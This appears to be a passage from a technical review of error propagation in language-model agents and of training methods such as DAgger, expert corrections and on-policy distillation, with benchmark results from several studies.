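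Serval then changed a single reply, around step 100, so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high some 20 steps later, because the model kept adding 1 correctly without fixing the earlier error. By Sinha and colleagues' definitions, turn accuracy was perfect and task accuracy was zero. Apparently, one planted mistake among a hundred replies was not enough to cause self-conditioning, or the task was too easy.

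Correct text was more disruptive. When a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both computers, while addition errors did not clearly increase. The block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model spot duplicates but also made the count go wrong in every run. Serval could not establish why, but the result means that an addition intended to help one part of a task can harm another.

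The model also missed or falsely reported more duplicates late in the run, even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. On one computer, the error rate rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 after it. On the other, it rose from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414. There were few errors, and late duplicates were harder because their originals could be further back, but the results are consistent with the finding that long runs lower accuracy even when the history contains no mistakes.

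### False figures in a chain of agents

Separate agents can pass on mistakes in the same way, with the added problem that each agent rewrites what it receives. Suppose a company made a profit of 100 million on sales of 400 million, but an agent reports the sales as 500 million. The next agent calculates a profit margin of 20% instead of 25%, and a third writes that margins are thin. A checker could catch the false sales figure by comparing it with the accounts, but the accounts contain no figure to compare with "thin".

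Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted 346 false statements at the first stage of a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses, then tested whether GPT-4o could detect them at each stage. Detection fell from 72.0% at the first stage to 50.9% at the fourth, and 23.7% of the errors reached the final report undetected.

In their model of the chain, an error has a 24.6% chance of going undetected at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Together, these rates would leave about 11% of errors undetected, less than half the reported share, so the figures probably don't all measure the same thing. The model also assumes that errors only become harder to detect. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which each agent's error depends on earlier errors and on chance, and can shrink or grow.

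With one check at the end of the chain, 58.4% of the errors survived, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. When the same checking tools were used at the handoffs between stages, 16.2% survived. Some of this advantage may come from checking more often, but errors are also easier to catch early, when the false figure still appears as a number.

Errors also compound among agents that work with images. *Visual Multi-Agent System* attributes this to later agents relying on the text that earlier agents wrote and paying less attention to the image.

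None of this shows how much a system would gain if its upstream agents were always right. The optical-fibre pipeline in *PCFBench* allows that comparison. Its four agents identify a fibre from an image, estimate how much light it loses, explain the loss and propose a design change. Besides the GPT-4o-mini results given earlier, Chen and colleagues report results for two other models. The table gives the success rate of the final design:

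| Model at every stage | Correct upstream answers | Actual upstream answers | Loss from upstream errors | Failures with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.785 | 0.655 | 0.130 | 0.215 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.755 | 0.620 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| Gemini-3.1-Lite | 0.595 | 0.425 | 0.170 | 0.405 |

Errors from earlier stages lowered scores by 13 to 17 points, but every model's final stage lost more points than that even when given perfect inputs.

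The paper also reports a *cascade rate*, which makes propagation look worse. When GPT-4o-mini misidentified the fibre, it later changed the design in the wrong direction 68.5% of the time, compared with 26.5% when it had identified the fibre correctly. Some of this difference may arise because unusual fibres are hard at both stages. Replacing the upstream answers avoids that problem because the fibres stay the same.

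### Keeping mistakes out of the input

When mistakes in a model's history cause later errors, a developer can remove the history. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's input, and its accuracy on the running sum improved as they kept fewer. This suits a task where only the last total matters, but an agent repairing a program may need something it read two hundred steps ago.

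An alternative is to restate the important facts. When Serval put the correct count before every message, all 20 runs with a planted error recovered, usually after one step. In 200-step runs with irrelevant text, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in 19 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, 5 never recovered and 4 recovered but later failed again. Ordinary software can supply a count, but in many tasks nothing outside the model keeps track of the right answer.

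Asking models to check their own work did not solve the problem. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the earlier total before each reply. Gemma3 improved at first, but the longer replies filled its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 in thinking mode barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Voting, or taking the most common of several replies, helped only in some cases. Voting at each turn barely improved the running sum, probably because every reply followed the same flawed history. In *PCFBench*, increasing the number of votes from 1 to 10 raised a combined score from 0.431 to 0.452, with settings that made the answers vary little. Voting worked better for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, where the attempts were independent and accuracy rose steadily with more votes. The model's accuracy declined when it repeatedly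 revised its own previous solution.

Revision can help when the model receives new information from outside. Chen and colleagues simulated each fibre the model proposed and gave it the result. Three rounds of this feedback increased the number of successful designs by two to five out of 20.

### Cleaning drafts and training for recovery

Cheng and colleagues tried to clean wrong drafts before a model used them. In one method, the model first revises the draft. In the other, it writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then keeps only the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy. The scores are for GPQA, with a final prompt that didn't ask for the draft to be checked:

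| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

Filtering worked better here, perhaps because the strategy comes from a model that hasn't yet read the mistake. Filtering was less successful on a code reasoning test, where Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% with a filtered draft and 75.8% with no draft. Both methods at least double the computation, and discarding the draft would often work as well. It still makes sense to keep drafts because many are correct, and a correct one helps a great deal.

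The team also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to recover from wrong drafts. They built 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. They trained the model to confirm and reuse correct drafts. When the draft was wrong, the target response identified the error and then solved the problem from scratch, using a solution the model had written without seeing any draft.

| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
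|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft, before fine-tuning | 51.9 | 51.9 | 40.2 | 58.6 |
| Wrong draft, before | 17.5 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Wrong draft, after | 40.6 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Correct draft, before | 73.1 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Correct draft, after | 50.6 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

Fine-tuning helped the model when it was given a wrong draft, mostly on one of the four competition sets, but removed nearly all the benefit of being given a correct one. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer, raised accuracy with wrong drafts by just 2 to 5 points.

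Averaged over the four sets, the original model scores 73% with a correct draft, 51% with none and 18% with a wrong one. Using drafts therefore raises its score if fewer than about 41% of them are wrong. Above that, discarding them all is better. The fine-tuned model averages 48% with correct drafts and 27% with wrong ones, so with any mixture of drafts it does worse than the original model does with none.

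## Training software agents on their own trajectories

A language-model agent that repairs software produces much of its own input. It searches files, edits code and runs tests, and every command and result stays in the history it reads at the next turn. If it settles on the wrong file early, its later turns start from histories that a better agent would rarely produce. Recordings of the better agent therefore contain few examples of how to recover from this kind of mistake.

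DAgger suits this case because a stronger language model can act as the expert. It can read any history and write the next step.

*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption for translation. On their own, a small recurrent network scored 28.6 BLEU and a large transformer scored 33.8. When the network started each translation and the transformer finished it, the score was 31.4, so the transformer could still improve a translation that the smaller model had started. The team then trained small models partly on their own output, with the transformer as a teacher supplying the target for every next word. After "The bird", such a teacher can give "flew" as the target, where scheduled sampling gave "bird". The small models trained this way scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than those trained without a teacher.

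### The history is the situation

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the situation at turn t as

s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_(t−1), o_(t−1))

Here x is the task, such as a bug report. Each action a contains the agent's reasoning and a command, and each o is the result the computer returns. Two agents with identical files can therefore be in different situations, for example if one of them first ran ten failed searches.

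In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far students' histories drift from an expert's. They ran the students and the expert repeatedly on ten software bugs, converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and compared the two groups using a Fréchet distance, the kind of measure behind FID. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, although the students had already trained on the expert's runs. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close to each other throughout. These results show that the covariate shift grows, but not how many failures it causes.

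### Who acts and who supplies the answer

Li, Qiang and colleagues describe four training methods with one formula. Each method collects situations s and actions a, then raises log π(a|s) for the student π, with a weight for each action:

| Method | Who produces the situations? | Whose actions does the student train on? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher's | Equal |
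| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student's | How well the run turned out |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student's | How much more probable the teacher finds the action than the student does |
| DAgger | Student and teacher | Teacher's | Equal |

Supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning, gives the student complete answers, but only for situations the teacher encountered. Reinforcement learning trains the student in situations it encounters itself, but a run of up to 100 turns may yield only a single pass-or-fail result. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but in its usual form it only scores what the student wrote, so a student that never tries the right command is not shown it in training.

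DAgger's theoretical advantage can also hold for learners that read long histories. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an agent is trained on expert actions paired with its own past attempts, its error grows linearly with the number of attempts. With offline training, the error can grow quadratically.

### Mixing teacher and student turns

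Li, Qiang and colleagues adapted DAgger to software repair by applying it one turn at a time. For every history, the teacher writes an action that becomes the label. The system carries out the teacher's action with probability β and the student's otherwise.

In a variant, the student acts alone for a random number of turns, between 0 and 40, and then the teacher finishes the run. The teacher still labels every turn, including the student's. The team calls this variant AggreVaTe-style, after a later algorithm related to DAgger.

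The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. The students trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each fix. Training lasted five rounds, each with a new batch of 512 runs.

The teacher's share β was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three, so the student never controlled most of a run. At β = 0.6, the student acts for an average of 1.7 turns in a row, and only about 3% of these stretches last five turns or more. In use, it has to manage dozens of turns alone. The method also differs from the original DAgger in that it discards runs that end without a valid patch and apparently trains each round only on the new batch.

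The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, of which 466 ran in the team's software. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
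| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

These scores are useful for comparing training methods on small models, not for judging what current agents can do. Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 tasks. Neither gain is conclusive, because with 466 tasks the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of nearly 3 points from chance alone. Support for mixing is somewhat stronger because the methods ranked in the same order for both students, and mixing also came first on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, though by only one task for the smaller student.

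The comparison with reinforcement learning is less direct, because it trained on a separate set of 293 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning used 684 successful teacher runs, far fewer than the 2,560 runs collected for mixing. In a comparison at equal amounts of training data, on 100 of the SWE-bench tasks, fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while mixing kept rising to 26%.

Much of what the students learned was to submit a patch at all. The untrained 4B model submitted one on 52% of tasks, compared with about 98% after any of the teacher-based methods. Dividing the tasks solved by the patches submitted gives 21% for the untrained model, 23% after fine-tuning, 24% after on-policy distillation and 28% after mixing. By this rough measure, only mixing made the patches much better, although the untrained model may have submitted patches mainly for easier tasks, which would inflate its percentage.

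### Does mixing reduce the mismatch?

Li, Qiang and colleagues measured covariate shift by letting the 4B student work alone on 100 tasks. They then computed the average KL divergence per token between the student's predictions and the teacher's in the situations the student reached.

With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With either form of mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This is what one would expect if a student that trains only on the teacher's runs keeps improving in the teacher's situations but not in its own.

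The same rise could come from ordinary overfitting. Telling the two causes apart would require measuring the divergence in the teacher's situations as well, which corresponds to the gold-input column of the four-way test. The result for on-policy distillation is more surprising, because that method directly trains the student to reduce this divergence on its own runs. After about 3,000 training samples, the divergence was still 0.126, when both forms of mixing had already reached 0.10.

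### Letting the expert finish

Lauffer and colleagues' *on-policy expert corrections* are an earlier, simpler adaptation. The student starts a run, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. In one example, the student fails to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then finds it, writes a patch and tests it. The system rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, without indicating that another model produced it.

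The only training targets are the expert's turns from runs whose patch passes the tests. The student's turns serve only as input.

Letting the expert take over gives up DAgger's guarantee, because the situations that follow are no longer those the student would reach alone. Lauffer and colleagues accept this for two reasons. First, they can test a finished run, but not a single suggested action that is never carried out. Second, training takes less compute because the expert's actions all belong to one continuous history, so the model can process them together, whereas in DAgger the labels differ from the actions in the history.

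The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives its results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Same kind of mixture, with the student's turns also used as targets | 31.8% |
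| Same kind of mixture, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Replacing some of the full expert runs with corrections gave better results with fewer runs. But using the student's own turns as targets cancelled nearly all of the gain, even though every run had ended in a working patch. Successful runs can include steps that aren't worth copying, such as a file-reading command that some of them repeated 20 times in a row. Removing under 4% of the runs for such repetition improved results by 3.6 points.

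The smaller, 7-billion-parameter student improved from 13.3% to 17% on another version of the benchmark. Using its own turns as targets made no difference, but keeping repetitive runs lowered the score to 11%.

If situations further into a student's run are more useful, later takeovers should help more. Lauffer and colleagues found a trend in this direction, with scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% for early, middle and late takeovers. This is weak evidence, because the difference between early and late takeovers is only eight tasks.

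Li, Qiang and colleagues' variant in which the teacher finishes the run is similar, but it also trains the student on the teacher's labels for the student's turns. Its success rate was 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points lower than that of turn-by-turn mixing, possibly because the teacher's actions produce all the situations after the single handover.

### An independent test of mixing

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tested turn mixing on simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The study is not an exact replication, because the teacher scores the student's words when the student acts, instead of supplying its own action, and the teacher's share of turns falls to zero for the last fifth of training.

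Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, mixing raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 15.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, from 16.1% to 19.9% with 1.7 billion, and from 21.1% to 25.4% with 4 billion. The teacher reached 27.7%.

The way the teacher withdrew mattered a great deal. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter student. The score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks:

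| Teacher's share of turns | Score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25% | 34.4 | 16.1% |
| Always 50% | 35.2 | 15.6% |
| Always 75% | 35.9 | 14.8% |
| Falls to zero, slowly at first (cosine) | 37.9 | 19.9% |
| Falls to zero at a steady rate | 36.1 | 17.0% |
| Falls exponentially | 34.4 | 15.8% |

With a constant share, more help from the teacher raised the score but lowered the number of tasks completed. Li, Zheng and colleagues explain that the student learns to imitate intermediate steps but gets too little practice at finishing tasks without help. This raises doubts about the 60% minimum in the software experiments, which nobody compared with a lower one. The two methods use different losses and tasks, so the best share may differ. Two of the three falling schedules gained little or nothing over ordinary on-policy distillation, which suggests the benefit depends on careful tuning.

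### On-policy distillation

The usual aim of on-policy distillation is to minimise the *reverse* KL divergence,

KL(π‖π_T) = E_π [ Σ_t ( log π(y_t|s_t) − log π_T(y_t|s_t) ) ]

where π is the student, π_T the teacher, y_t the token at position t and s_t everything before it. E_π averages over the student's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward version, KL(π_T‖π), which averages over the teacher's responses.

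In practice, each token the student writes receives a reward of

A_t = log π_T(y_t|s_t) − log π(y_t|s_t)

Suppose the student gives a word a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3 and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.47 and the word becomes more likely.

In 2020, Lin and colleagues used a teacher model to train a student on the student's own output, with a forward loss. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the reverse divergence to MiniLLM, a 2024 method by Gu and colleagues. Also in 2024, Agarwal and colleagues published generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which mixes fixed training data with the student's own output and allows a choice of divergences.

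Thinking Machines popularised a simple recipe in October 2025. The company's *On-Policy Distillation* presents it as a remedy for training in contexts that the teacher often reaches but the student may not. *ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the recipe updates each token using only that token's reward. This makes training simpler, but the model isn't penalised for a plausible early choice that leads to trouble 500 tokens later. The book summariser's separate rewards for each task had the same limitation.

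Developers of released models have adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's flagship model, was trained with more than ten specialised teacher models that scored its output. Qwen3's developers reported that, for their smaller models, the method gave better results than reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the GPU hours.

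### When the student is too weak

*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme failure when a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher on the same three kinds of agent task. The student's divergence from the teacher rose during training instead of falling, and its final success rate averaged 0.17%. The divergence also grew from turn to turn within a run.

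One remedy limits how many turns the student has to handle. In one version, training starts with only the first turn of each run and gradually adds later turns. In the other, the student takes over from the teacher near the end of a successful run, then at earlier and earlier points as training continues. Both versions raised the average success rate to between 18% and 19%. Training also took up to 32% less time because early runs were short.

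Such a collapse isn't inevitable. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained a student of the same size with ordinary on-policy distillation and got an average success rate of 16.1%. When they tried the first version of Wang and colleagues' remedy, the rate rose only to 17.5%. The two teams used slightly different teachers, and the formulas they give for the loss use opposite directions of the KL divergence. Either difference could explain why one student collapsed and the other did not.

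A deeper problem is that the teacher is also a language model, so mistakes in its input can lead it to make more mistakes. DAgger's theory assumes that the expert gives good answers in every situation. A driver still knows how to steer at the edge of the track, but a teacher given twenty turns of misguided work may repeat the mistaken assumptions behind it.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher whose predictions are split between continuing a failed line of reasoning and turning back. If the student's output has become repetitive, the teacher may also predict more repetition, which gives the student no useful training signal. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student trained only on problems it got wrong became less accurate on new problems, even as its divergence from the teacher fell. It was learning to match the teacher in situations where the teacher's predictions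 were poor.

Here the teacher becomes less reliable as the student's mistakes accumulate, whereas the noisy teacher that Sriraman and colleagues analysed was equally likely to err at every step.

One way to test a teacher is to have it complete a student's partial attempt. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) did this for mathematics problems and found that the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the wrong attempt it had to continue got longer. The test roughly measures u, the extra loss a mistake causes if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger's guarantee is weak unless u is small.

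By this test, Claude, the expert in Lauffer and colleagues' software experiments, was useful but fallible. When it took over from the 32-billion-parameter student, 62% of the runs succeeded, compared with 36% of the student's own runs. Claude had already solved every task at least once.

A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. The most capable teacher in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) failed to improve its student. Success could be predicted from whether the teacher's token scores distinguished the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that, for distillation to work, the models must reason in compatible ways and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already learned.

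### Shorter rollouts and older ones

Liang and colleagues found that the teacher's predictions became less certain later in a response and that the student's tokens increasingly fell outside those the teacher considered most likely. Their method, ADWIN, therefore trains on only the first part of each response. To choose the length, it occasionally completes a few responses in the background, computes the update from the full text, and picks the shortest length whose update has a cosine similarity of at least about 0.71 with the full one. At that threshold, the part of the full update that the shorter one captures is as large as the part it misses.

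The options ranged from 64 to 2,048 tokens, although a full response could have 8,192. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the shorter responses led to an average score of 40.3 on mathematics and programming tests, compared with 37.2 for full responses, and required about a quarter of the computation.

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the student's responses once, before training, and reused them throughout, which seems to contradict the reason for DAgger. The teacher's scores for those responses also stayed fixed, but the student's probabilities changed as it learned, which changed the rewards.

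This did better than fresh responses for 14 of 17 pairs of student and teacher. The table gives average scores on four mathematics competitions for three of the pairs. Overlap is the average share of the student's 64 most probable next tokens that are also among the teacher's top 64:

| Student | Overlap | Fresh responses | Fixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 26.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 44.9 | 57.4 |
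| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 89.3% | 74.1 | 74.1 |

Zhao and colleagues took the 26.2 figure from another paper, but they ran the 4B comparison themselves and found nearly as large a gain. Across all pairs, fixed responses helped more when overlap was low (correlation −0.73). Training was up to 11.4 times faster.

The student's situations still mattered, since using the teacher's responses instead of the student's gave worse results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that good training data must be familiar to both models. Fresh responses match the student best, but when the models differ, these responses tend to grow longer during training and become less like anything the teacher would write. The initial responses are a compromise, like the frozen copy that supplied forecasts for fine-tuning a weather model.

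They also found that training on complete responses was better than training on the same number of tokens from the beginnings of more responses. This result and ADWIN's success could both hold, though they seem to conflict, because ADWIN was compared with training on complete *fresh* responses, whose later parts are the least reliable. Neither study involved agents that act over many turns, which might learn much less about the later stages of a task from a fixed set of early failures.

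### Different losses, different targets

Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation differ both in their losses and in who produces the situations the student trains on, so comparing them doesn't isolate covariate shift. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of the loss when a student learns from several teachers. When the teachers are weighted equally, the forward divergence leads to the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, while the reverse divergence leads to their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1.

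Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an expert gives the correct one 90%. The table shows the probability that the student should learn to give it, depending on a second teacher:

| Second teacher's probability for the correct answer | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 9% |

The reverse loss preserves more of the expert's confidence when the other teacher spreads its probability evenly across the answers, but one teacher that gives the correct answer almost no probability can suppress that answer in the student. This can matter even with a single teacher, because developers often add a penalty that keeps the student close to its initial version, which Di and colleagues treat as a second teacher. A weak student that initially gives the correct answer almost no probability would then be hard to correct.

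The geometric mean also favours a first word if the teachers agree about what should follow it. If they phrase a correct solution differently but would continue a wrong one in the same way, the student can learn to prefer the wrong start. This effect can become large in long responses, because small differences at each word multiply over hundreds of words.

Li, Zheng and colleagues' agents completed the most tasks, 19.9%, when trained with the reverse loss on the student's turns and the forward loss on the teacher's. They completed 17.8% with the reverse loss on all turns, 17.0% with the forward loss on all turns, and 15.5% with the forward loss on the student's turns and the reverse loss on the teacher's. The choice of loss made about as much difference as adding the teacher's turns.

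### Access to a teacher and its cost

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token the student generates, and providers of closed models often don't share these probabilities. *Pass the Baton* (2026) mentions variants that work without them. DAgger and expert corrections need only the teacher's text, so a closed model such as Claude can serve as the expert.

DAgger requires more work from the teacher than on-policy distillation, however. The teacher has to write a complete action at every turn, including those where the student acts, whereas in on-policy distillation it scores all the tokens of a finished response in one pass. If the 2,560 runs in Li, Qiang and colleagues' experiment had averaged 40 turns, the teacher would have written about 100,000 actions. Training on expert corrections requires fewer expert actions, because the expert writes nothing until it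 takes over, but this method discards every run that fails the tests. On a harder set of tasks, Lauffer and colleagues could keep only about one run in eight.
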